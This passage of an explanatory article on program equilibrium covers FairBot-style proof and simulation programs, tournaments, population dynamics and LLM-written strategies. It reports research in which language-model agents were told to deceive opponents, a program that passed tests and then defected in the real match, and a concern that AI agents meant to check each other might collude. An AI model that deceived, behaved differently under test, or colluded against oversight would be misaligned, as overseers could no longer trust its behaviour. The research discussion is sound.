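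A simulating program designed to exploit CooperateBot would also have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, but it can run the opponent only against some actual source code. Running the opponent against DefectBot, as in PrudentBot's second test, shows only how the opponent treats DefectBot. Oesterheld notes that the difficulty eases if programs may run but not read each other, because a simulator can then replace every call to itself with a chosen action.

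### A simulating program against a proving one

If one programmer submits FairBot, which uses proof, and the other submits ε-grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, the two programs still cooperate, whatever random number ε-grounded FairBot draws. Oesterheld proved this with Löb's theorem.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □g → f | FairBot's code |
| 2 | f → g | ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot |
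| 3 | □g → g | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | g | Löb's theorem, line 3 |

FairBot finds the proof of g and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. Playing ε-grounded FairBot is much like playing a copy of oneself, so the proof resembles the one for two identical FairBots.

PA has no built-in notion of probability, but the proof hardly needs one. Oesterheld treats the random number as an endless string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates at once when the first n bits are all 0. Line 2 then requires checking only two cases: strings that begin with n zeros and strings that do not.

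FairBot needs a proof budget in an actual match, because otherwise the simulation might never end. The proof above ignores budgets. Simulation also saves no time here, because whoever runs DupocBot(k) has to wait for its whole search to finish.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against ε-grounded FairBot, it can prove this without Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from that program's code.

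The original PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot because it requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. With that change, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough given the payoffs. To choose θ, a designer has to guess how large an ε other people will use. A low θ does not make PrudentBot less safe, because its safety depends on its other test, which checks whether the opponent cooperates with it.

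### Several opponents

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both of the others. But if each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so the probability h that it finishes satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the program has only a one in nine chance of returning an action.

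Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one other player. In a three-player dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points, a program can simulate one of the others at random and copy its move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that this sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. The method fails in games where the players must punish whoever defected first, because a player that defects in the simulation might be punishing someone else.

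The same paper, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, solves the problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program takes an endless sequence of random numbers as input and counts the numbers, T in total, that come before the first one below ε.

1. If T is 0, the program plays its opening move.
2. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program then finds a smaller count.
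3. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its move accordingly.

All the simulations stop at the same number in the sequence, so the depth is never more than T. The program can also look back over the entire history, which makes grim trigger possible. The expected running time is still infinite for small ε if the program reruns a simulation every time it comes up, but storing and reusing the results makes the expected time finite, and it then grows only polynomially in 1/ε as long as the strategies are quick to compute.

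DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) had already used coordinated stopping for more than two players, in games where players also hold private information. The paper's programs share a device that detects how deeply a call is nested and gives every program at that depth the same signal.

### With shared random numbers

If all players read the same public sequence of random numbers, their simulations agree with one another and with the real match. Cooper and colleagues proved that the programs can then sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating on a random signal, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could limit that player to. For example, in the version of the dilemma where exploitation pays 10, the programs can use the public numbers to choose who exploits whom, so that each player gets 5 on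 average. Mennen needed infinitely many modal agents, of ever higher rank, to get the same result.

The players have to agree on a public source of random numbers and a way to read time steps from it, which the original ε-grounded FairBot does not require. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their interaction no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

Private random numbers also cause problems here, and the construction lets programs punish anyone who uses them. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives the example of choosing a password. Under this scheme, everyone could predict everyone else's password, and only the threat of punishment would keep them from using it.

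### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own sequence, it passes that sequence to its simulations, so it and its opponents see different histories. A player who defects with probability q can then arrange for each opponent to detect a defection with probability at most q, independently of whether the player actually defects.

Cooper and colleagues call a game additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In such games, private randomness is enough to sustain every combination of payoffs that independent choices can produce, again provided each player gets strictly more than the guaranteed minimum. The prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs is additively separable, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so shared randomness adds nothing there.

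Simulation can go wrong in other games, such as a trust game. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4. If the second player's program randomly keeps everything a quarter of the time, it receives the money three times in four and keeps $3 of it on average. Its overall average is then $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4.

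Suppose the first player's program runs the other program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. This cuts the $2.25 to about $1.69, and no other rate of greed earns more than $2, so sending and sharing is an equilibrium. This works because the second player's program can be fair without simulating anyone. The programs described above, which all simulate each other, cannot sustain this outcome.

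The most general class that Cooper and colleagues consider contains all *simulationist* programs, which use the other programs' code only by running it against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs. A game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces illustrates a limit that even these programs have.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
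- One pirate alone who hires a lawyer pays a coin if nobody defects, and stops no defection.
- Two pirates who both hire a lawyer enforce an equal split worth 9 each.

Shared randomness makes cooperation stable because the other two pirates can notice a defection together and both hire lawyers. Without it, they often fail to act together. Against the programs that count time steps, pirate 1 can get at least 10.65 on average by defecting three-quarters of the time, whichever punishment the other two choose.

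No simulationist program can fix this if players are not allowed to threaten to run forever. The proof defines a program's time step as the greatest depth of its nested simulations. Other programs can observe a program's action at a given time step only from a later step. Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from t on. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect from t + 1 on, and deterring that would require pirate 1's program to reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

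The limit doesn't apply to CliqueBot-style programs, because they compare texts and don't need to catch a defector in a simulation. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld expected that proof-based programs with shared randomness, perhaps combined with some ε-grounded simulation, could sustain the full range of outcomes, but nobody had published a proof of this.

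## Testing programs in tournaments and populations

A programmer who does not know which program the opponent will submit needs to know how a program does against many others. To compare a set of programs, one works out the outcome of every pairing, usually including each program against a copy of itself, and enters the payoffs in a table.

A tournament scores each program by adding up its row of the payoff table. Among the eight programs in the table that introduced PrudentBot, FairBot and PrudentBot tie for first with 16 points each. If a second CooperateBot enters, PrudentBot beats FairBot by 19 points to 18. If a second copy of x ↔ □□y enters instead, FairBot beats PrudentBot by 18 to 17. A program's ranking therefore depends on which other programs enter, and even entries with no chance of winning can change the winner.

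To search for equilibria, one checks whether either player would gain by switching to another program on the list. Players may also choose among programs at random. Duclaux and colleagues point out that adding a program that always does worse than some other program on the list leaves the equilibria unchanged. But a new program can break an equilibrium if a player would gain by switching to it. The search also does not show which equilibrium the players would reach.

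Population models address that last question. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model, programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. The result depends on the starting mix as well as on which programs are on the list, and a program that is absent at the start never appears.

### The 2013 tournament

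Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in 2013 and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013). Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, but never a copy of itself. A program that failed to answer got the score it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got the score it would have got against a defector. Nobody could therefore raise their own score by crashing or by making the opponent crash.

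Three of the 21 entries were identical CooperateBots, four played at random, and many of the others ran the opponent's code. Nobody entered a plain DefectBot. The top three scorers ignored the opponent's code and chose at random.

A single round of random play is a noisy test, so one reader ran the whole tournament another hundred times and averaged the scores.

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
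|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | chose C or D with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | chose C or D with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | simulated the opponent, with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated the opponent and looked for changes in its length | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
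| Three entrants | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | about 26.1 each |

The three CooperateBots were the same program, yet their official scores differed by four points. The official winner led Quinn by only six points, and in the reruns Quinn came first. A single round with a prize for first place also favors risky programs, because widely varying scores make a program more likely to finish first once.

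The example entry in the rules cooperated with any opponent that would cooperate with a CooperateBot, and several entrants used similar tests. Quinn's program exploited these tests by passing them and then defecting. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1.

Before the tournament, a LessWrong user proposed the idea behind ε-grounded FairBot under the name MimicBot. Oesterheld published it five years later. The entry from selbram was a MimicBot that also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. selbram had expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation, but in the official run the program defected against everyone. Another reader found that nearly all the programs that cooperated with it would have cooperated with DefectBot too. Its high score is therefore evidence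 that defection scored well in this field, but we can infer little from it about ε-grounded FairBot.

None of the entrants who explained their programs had used proof search. The program closest to PrudentBot was nshepperd's, which replaced both of PrudentBot's proofs with simulations. nshepperd then dropped the test against DefectBot, fearing that exploiting CooperateBots would provoke programs that checked for it. Dropping the test was probably a mistake, since the field included three CooperateBots, but it mattered less than a bug that crashed the program whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. The program averaged 26.55 in the reruns.

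Random opponents caused a different problem for simulators, because a random program can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. A simulator could detect the randomness by running the opponent many times, and then defect. Some entrants said they would have added this check if they had expected so many random programs. Mennen was disappointed with the results and did not want to run another tournament without rules that made effective programs easier to write.

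### Later tournaments

In 2014 the LessWrong user tetronian2 organised a tournament in the language Haskell. Programs could run each other but not read each other's code, so they could not compare texts as CliqueBot does. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and the lowest scorers dropped out after each stage. The organiser ran the contest of eleven programs 1,000 times, and in 963 runs the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three used simulation to find out whether an opponent would punish defection. DefectBot never got past the first stage. However, a player in a 100-round match can punish a defection in later rounds, so the results are weak evidence about the one-shot game.

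*The Darwin Game* (2020) announced a population tournament based on a variant of the repeated dilemma. Each entrant started with 100 copies of a program, and the organiser paired the copies at random. Some entrants formed a clique around a shared program called CloneBot. In *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, one participant describes pretending to want to join so they could read the clique's code. The participant found an exploitable mistake and went along with the clique only after the clique's organiser had fixed it. Members of a clique have to negotiate the text they will share, and people can cheat during that negotiation, before any program runs.

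### Eight programs and their equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues avoided bugs and noise by using outcomes that they had proved in Lean. Their eight programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, all with the same large proof budget where they need one. The other four run the opponent's code against fixed test programs:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot.
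- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

In the study, a program's payoff is 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The proved outcomes therefore give the program on the left the following payoffs.

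| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
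| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 7 |

DupocBot would win a tournament among these programs. Its matches with DBot and EBot depend on the open question about proof length, and the table shows the case where the proofs DupocBot needs do not fit in its budget. If they do fit, both matches end in mutual cooperation, and DupocBot ties with TitForTatBot at 13.

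Duclaux and colleagues then listed the equilibria when players can pick programs at random. There are infinitely many, but 21 extreme ones generate all the rest, much as corners determine a polygon. These 21 form three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs in use | Probability of (C, C) | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
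| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Suppose a player picks CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. By the payoff table, an opponent who cooperates with all three earns 2, but would earn 3c by switching to DefectBot or 2c + 3t by switching to OBot. In equilibrium neither amount can exceed 2, so c is at most 2/3 and c + t is at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

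This minimum depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 1/4, because mutual defection is then less harmful and it takes more DupocBots to remove the advantage of exploitation.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

To see which equilibria a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting mixes of the eight programs. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between about 15% and 100%.

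DupocBot can spread even when defectors dominate. It gets 0 against DefectBot, just as DefectBot does against itself, but it gets 2 against a copy of itself. When DupocBots are very rare, they seldom meet each other, so their share of the population grows slowly.

The study repeated the analysis with other lists of programs.

| Programs | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
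|---|---|---|
| Seven, without CupodBot | 21 | 100% |
| The original eight | 21 | 100% |
| Ten, with two "troll" programs | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with the trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | 69 | 100% |

One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. It therefore gives DefectBot 3 points and DupocBot 0. With the trolls present, 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC brought full cooperation back, since CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot but DupocTrollBot does not single it out. (DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's.)

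With the original eight programs and the two unresolved matches decided the other way, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The remaining 41 were still defecting at the end. Duclaux and colleagues say DupocBot invades such populations very slowly, so a longer run might have changed the figure.

PrudentBot is missing from all four lists, although the study worked out its matches separately. If the proof that PrudentBot(k) needs about DupocBot does not fit in its budget, PrudentBot gets the same payoffs as DefectBot: 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against both TitForTatBot and DupocBot. Adding it to the original eight programs then leaves the fully cooperative equilibria intact. If the proof does fit, PrudentBot gets 2 against DupocBot. A player facing one-third DupocBots and two-thirds CooperateBots could then earn 8/3 by switching to PrudentBot, so that mix would no longer be an equilibrium,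 but both players choosing DupocBot still would be.

### Would FairBots drift into defection?

A reader of the LessWrong summary of the 2014 paper predicted a much worse future for a population of FairBots. A CooperateBot among FairBots earns 2, the same as the FairBots, so CooperateBots can accumulate through random mutation. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can invade. The reader expected the population to end in lasting mutual defection unless it happened to become a clique first, and thought that starting with PrudentBots would not help because they can mutate into FairBots.

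The first half of this argument is correct. With the standard payoffs, if a share c of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a new DefectBot earns 1 + 2c, so it does better than the others when c exceeds 1/2.

The collapse can last only if chance first eliminates the FairBots, which can happen only in a finite population. When DefectBots are present, CooperateBots decline relative to FairBots, because a CooperateBot gets 0 against DefectBot and a FairBot gets 1. Let f be the FairBots' share of this mixed population. A FairBot's average payoff exceeds a DefectBot's by f − c, so the FairBots outgrow the DefectBots once they outnumber the CooperateBots. Under the replicator dynamics, a population of these three programs therefore always returns to cooperation if it starts with any FairBots.

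Even then, defection is not stable by the objector's own definition, which requires that a player who shifts a tiny probability to another program does worse and that the other player has no better reply. A player who has always submitted DefectBot loses nothing by shifting a tiny probability to FairBot, and the other player's best reply then becomes FairBot. New FairBots can therefore become established among DefectBots.

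PrudentBots also slow the drift. Among FairBots and a share c of CooperateBots, a PrudentBot earns 2 + c, so PrudentBots spread, which reduces what CooperateBots earn. This works even if reasoning lowers a program's payoff. Suppose the search lowers FairBot's payoff by a small amount e and PrudentBot's by 2e. A population with a share e of CooperateBots, e/2 of PrudentBots and the rest FairBots is then balanced, with every program earning 2 − e.

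But PrudentBot cooperates with some exploitable programs, such as JustBot, so FairBots could drift into JustBots without PrudentBot treating them differently.

The study by Duclaux and colleagues cannot settle the matter, because its populations are infinite and have no mutation. Programs with equal payoffs keep their relative shares, so drift cannot occur. The results give the objection some support, since CooperateBots survived in most populations and DupocBot's share sometimes ended close to the 1/9 minimum. A test would need finite populations and ongoing mutation at a range of rates. Mutation can also protect cooperation, because a small, steady supply of DefectBots gives FairBots a constant advantage over CooperateBots.

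The objector is right that a clique of CliqueBots is stable, but it is stable because of the same brittleness that led Barasz and colleagues to look for an alternative.

### Programs that language models write and read

Another way to predict an opponent's behavior from its source code is to use a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, instead of searching for proofs in PA. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers.

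| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names had little effect on the best models, so they were not just recognising familiar labels such as "tit for tat". They did significantly worse on programs that use randomness. Such programs had also caused problems for the simulators in 2013. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher.

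An imperfect prediction can still support cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever a model predicts that its opponent will, and the prediction is wrong with probability e whatever the opponent does. With the standard payoffs, the opponent gets 2(1 − e) by cooperating and 1 + 2e by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice if e is below 1/4. The best models' error rate of about 12% is well below this limit. But that figure is an average over programs that nobody wrote to fool a model, and a real opponent could look for code whose behavior the model predicts wrongly. FairBot, which relies on proofs, does not have this weakness.

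Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the opponent takes their coins. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the opponent's previous program, described a new strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. The programs could also read each other's code, and the agents wrote routines that parsed it for particular features.

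The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures. The experiment used a single model and only ten runs per pairing, so it provides modest evidence that visible code makes deception unprofitable.

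In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that populations of agents converge to approximate program equilibria. The word "approximate" matters because the agents try only the alternatives they happen to write.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to write and improve programs. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a reply, and revises it using the scores from play and the results of tests that check whether the code runs. The players take turns doing this. Lin and colleagues present the method as a looser form of program equilibrium, in which the model interprets the opponent's code approximately instead of searching for proofs as FairBot does.

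They report that the method solves several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a task in which agents on a grid must work together to collect food. Players in these games mainly need to settle on matching actions, and they have no temptation to exploit a cooperative partner, as they would in the prisoner's dilemma. The results show that a model can adapt a program to its partner's code, but they do not test whether the program would be safe against an opponent that gains by misleading it.

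## What the matches show about reasoning with an opponent

The work on programs grew out of an older question about whether two people who can predict each other have a reason to cooperate even when they play only once. FairBot shows that two programs can cooperate under these conditions. People disagree about whether this has any bearing on rational choice, and whether real players can ever read each other well enough for it to matter.

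### The argument from symmetry

Howard traces the case for cooperating to Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966. If both players are completely rational and each knows this about the other, Row can reason that Column is very similar to Row and faces the same problem. Column will therefore reach the same decision, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Row should cooperate. Howard calls this "clearly an unusual argument" and adds that Rapoport did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution.

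The same reasoning applies to voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but Howard points out that voting would be rational if your decision to vote meant that a large group of like-minded citizens also voted.

The best-known version comes from Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of magazine columns. Players are *superrational* if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter compares them to two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it also changes her mind about what the other child wrote, but the other child's answer stays the same. Hofstadter therefore recommends cooperating even if the other players' choices are already in sealed envelopes on your desk,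 because any logic that leads you to defect will have led them to defect too.

Hofstadter tested this on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to symmetry. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. This is a problem for the argument, because superrational players need to know that the others are superrational, and most of these very bright people were not.

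Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* sets out economists' standard reply. Economists agree that two rational players will act alike, but point out that they also act alike if both defect. To check whether defecting is rational, a player has to compare it with cooperating. She can't assume that the other player would switch with her, because the two act alike only as long as both act rationally.

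In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) argues that a player must be able to deal with opponents who think differently, and that rational players should be able to exploit bad play. Otherwise the player resembles the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. In the same passage, which Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore proposes that players exchange code numbers. This gives each player information about the other, so neither has to assume that they think alike. Binmore still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

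### What FairBot adds

FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof about its opponent's code, and its reasoning doesn't depend on the opponent resembling it or copying its move. The opponent can be a quite different program. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, for example, although they treat CooperateBot differently. PrudentBot also meets Binmore's demand that a rational player exploit bad play, since it scores 3 points by defecting against CooperateBot, and it still cooperates with a copy of itself. LaVictoire, who announced the 2014 paper on LessWrong, presents the result as superrationality in action and stresses that the programs cooperate "for genuine reasons" that need not involve being clones.

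Identical programs can also fail to cooperate. The reversed program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and two copies of it both defect, even though each can read the other's full source code. Symmetry guarantees that they take the same action but doesn't determine which one.

Rapoport and Hofstadter choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection by comparing payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, so both players cooperate. FairBot's code doesn't include the payoffs, so it would cooperate with its copy even if mutual cooperation were worth less than mutual defection. The programmer compared the payoffs beforehand and made cooperation the action that requires a proof. The match shows that accurate prediction can support cooperation, although neither program works out that cooperating is in anyone's interest.

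### If the programmers are the players

A defender of the dominance argument can accept these results by treating the programmers as the players and the programs as their choices. In that game, a programmer who switches programs may change what the opponent's program does, so DefectBot is not a dominant choice, and two FairBots are an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

This equilibrium also passes Dekel and Gul's test. Suppose Column's program stays fixed as FairBot while Row considers every alternative. Column's action changes only because FairBot reads a different text, and no text earns Row more than 2. Row therefore has a reason to submit FairBot that doesn't depend on symmetry or on assuming that Column would switch too.

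On this reading, the original dilemma is unchanged. As Levine puts it, defection is dominant in a single play if the players are opaque to each other, and exchanging code creates a new game by removing that condition. This account has no obvious gap for the programmers, but it leaves out the program's own decision.

### If the program is the player

The second reading starts after the programmers have submitted their programs, and compares a program's decision to Newcomb's problem. In Dekel and Gul's version, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains either nothing or $1 million. You can take box B alone or both boxes. A genie with deep insight into your mind has already put the million in box B if you will take only that box, and left it empty if you will take both. Whatever is in box B, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Yet people who take only box B leave with $1 million, while people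 who take both leave with $1,000.

Howard described a match of this kind in 1988. A program on a fast computer works out what a slower program will do against it, then plays the same move. The slower program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it does best to cooperate, despite the dominance argument. Barasz and colleagues extend the analogy to the exchange of source code in general. They draw on philosophical alternatives to the two main theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for.

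This reading rests on the fact that a deterministic program's output follows from its code and input, just as 39 follows from 507 ÷ 13. If the opponent predicts that output correctly and plays the same move, only (C, C) and (D, D) can occur, so the program is choosing between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 1. The dominance argument favors defection because 3 is better than 2, but the program could get 3 only if the same code, with the same input, both cooperated in the prediction and defected in the match.

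Dekel and Gul would still take both boxes, so a genie that predicts as well as the story claims would leave box B empty. If they then took only box B, the genie would be wrong and they would get nothing. They think it is contradictory to suppose that a genie could be right even about people who don't make the choice it predicted.

Both readings lead to the same choice of program before the match. They differ over what a person should do after being accurately predicted but before acting. On the first reading, that person should defect, and should have made a binding commitment earlier if possible. On the second, the person should cooperate even without such a commitment. Modal combat can't settle this, because a FairBot can't reconsider once it is running.

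### Opponents who can hide their code

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet". In their model, the exchange of source code is perfectly reliable, and the necessary computations might be intractably long. People's ability to read each other resembles this exchange only very slightly. Governments and corporations may be closer, but applying the results to them would not be straightforward either. The theorems show that a more advanced approach to decisions is possible, but not that it is practical.

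A reader of LaVictoire's post similarly objected that most real-world cooperation relies on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and that people rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can reliably read. Levine lists what people use instead, such as tone of voice, body language and facial expressions, and costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) doubts that the low-effort signals work. Game theorists call the belief that people can reliably reveal their dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and Binmore says any newspaper has plenty of examples of successful deceit. Slightly more than half of laboratory subjects do cooperate the first time they play the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore attributes this to habits from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish defectors. In experiments on contributing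 to a common fund, about 90% of subjects end up giving nothing after practice.

Howard illustrates the problem of disguise with a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity would exploit them. CliqueBot is not vulnerable in this way because it checks the code that determines how its opponent plays. FairBot's proof is also about that code. But both programs are safe only if the code they read is the code that runs. A player who could display FairBot's code while running DefectBot would get 3 against FairBot.

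Players may not need certainty, however. *Translucent Players* (2016) models people who believe that others will detect their intentions with some probability α. Suppose Column will cooperate unless it detects that Row intends to defect, in which case it will defect too. With the standard payoffs, Row expects 3 − 2α from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so cooperation is at least as good if α is 1/2 or more. Because α is Row's belief and not the actual chance of detection, Row may cooperate even when it could have defected undetected.

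### When a change of behaviour goes unseen

Duclaux and colleagues make the worry about disguise precise. In their model of partial access, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but other programs may produce the same one.

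A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could play either action by substituting a program that looks the same to the opponent.

*Theorem.* If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. (This covers players who each submit one program, without choosing at random.)

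Suppose Row's program cooperates in some equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Row could replace it with a program that looks the same to Column but defects. Column's program would receive the same belief as before and take the same action, so Row would gain a point. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column, which leaves only mutual defection. Conversely, two programs that always defect are an equilibrium whatever they can learn about each other.

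In the prisoner's dilemma, if even one player can deviate undetectably, both players defect in every equilibrium. If Row can, Row defects in every equilibrium. Column would then get 0 by cooperating but can guarantee at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so Column defects too.

If Column tests Row's program without reading its code, Row can write a program that passes the tests and defects in the real match, much as Quinn did in the 2013 tournament. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if a program cannot tell them apart from the match.

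### How much access is enough?

The theorem does not rule out cooperation when access is partial. Duclaux and colleagues explored different levels of partial access, using the eight programs and the payoffs from their population study. They are concerned that cooperation between programs can harm third parties. They call it collusion when AI agents that should check one another cooperate instead.

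They varied two quantities:

- *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces.
- *Caution* is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. The program works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity, and cooperates if their combined probability is at least this high.

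Suppose DupocBot's caution is 0.8, and it assigns probability 0.85 to its opponent being another DupocBot and 0.15 to its being DefectBot. It cooperates because 0.85 is above 0.8. If the opponent is DefectBot, DupocBot is exploited, which could never happen when it read its opponent's full code.

The study used two kinds of partial information. Programs are harder to tell apart in the first kind if they act alike against the others, and in the second if their code is similar. For each combination of transparency and caution, the study listed the equilibria and simulated populations from random starting mixes.

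Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The rule for cooperating helps explain the jump, since a small rise in probability can take a program past its required level and switch its action from D to C. Below the transparency threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling.

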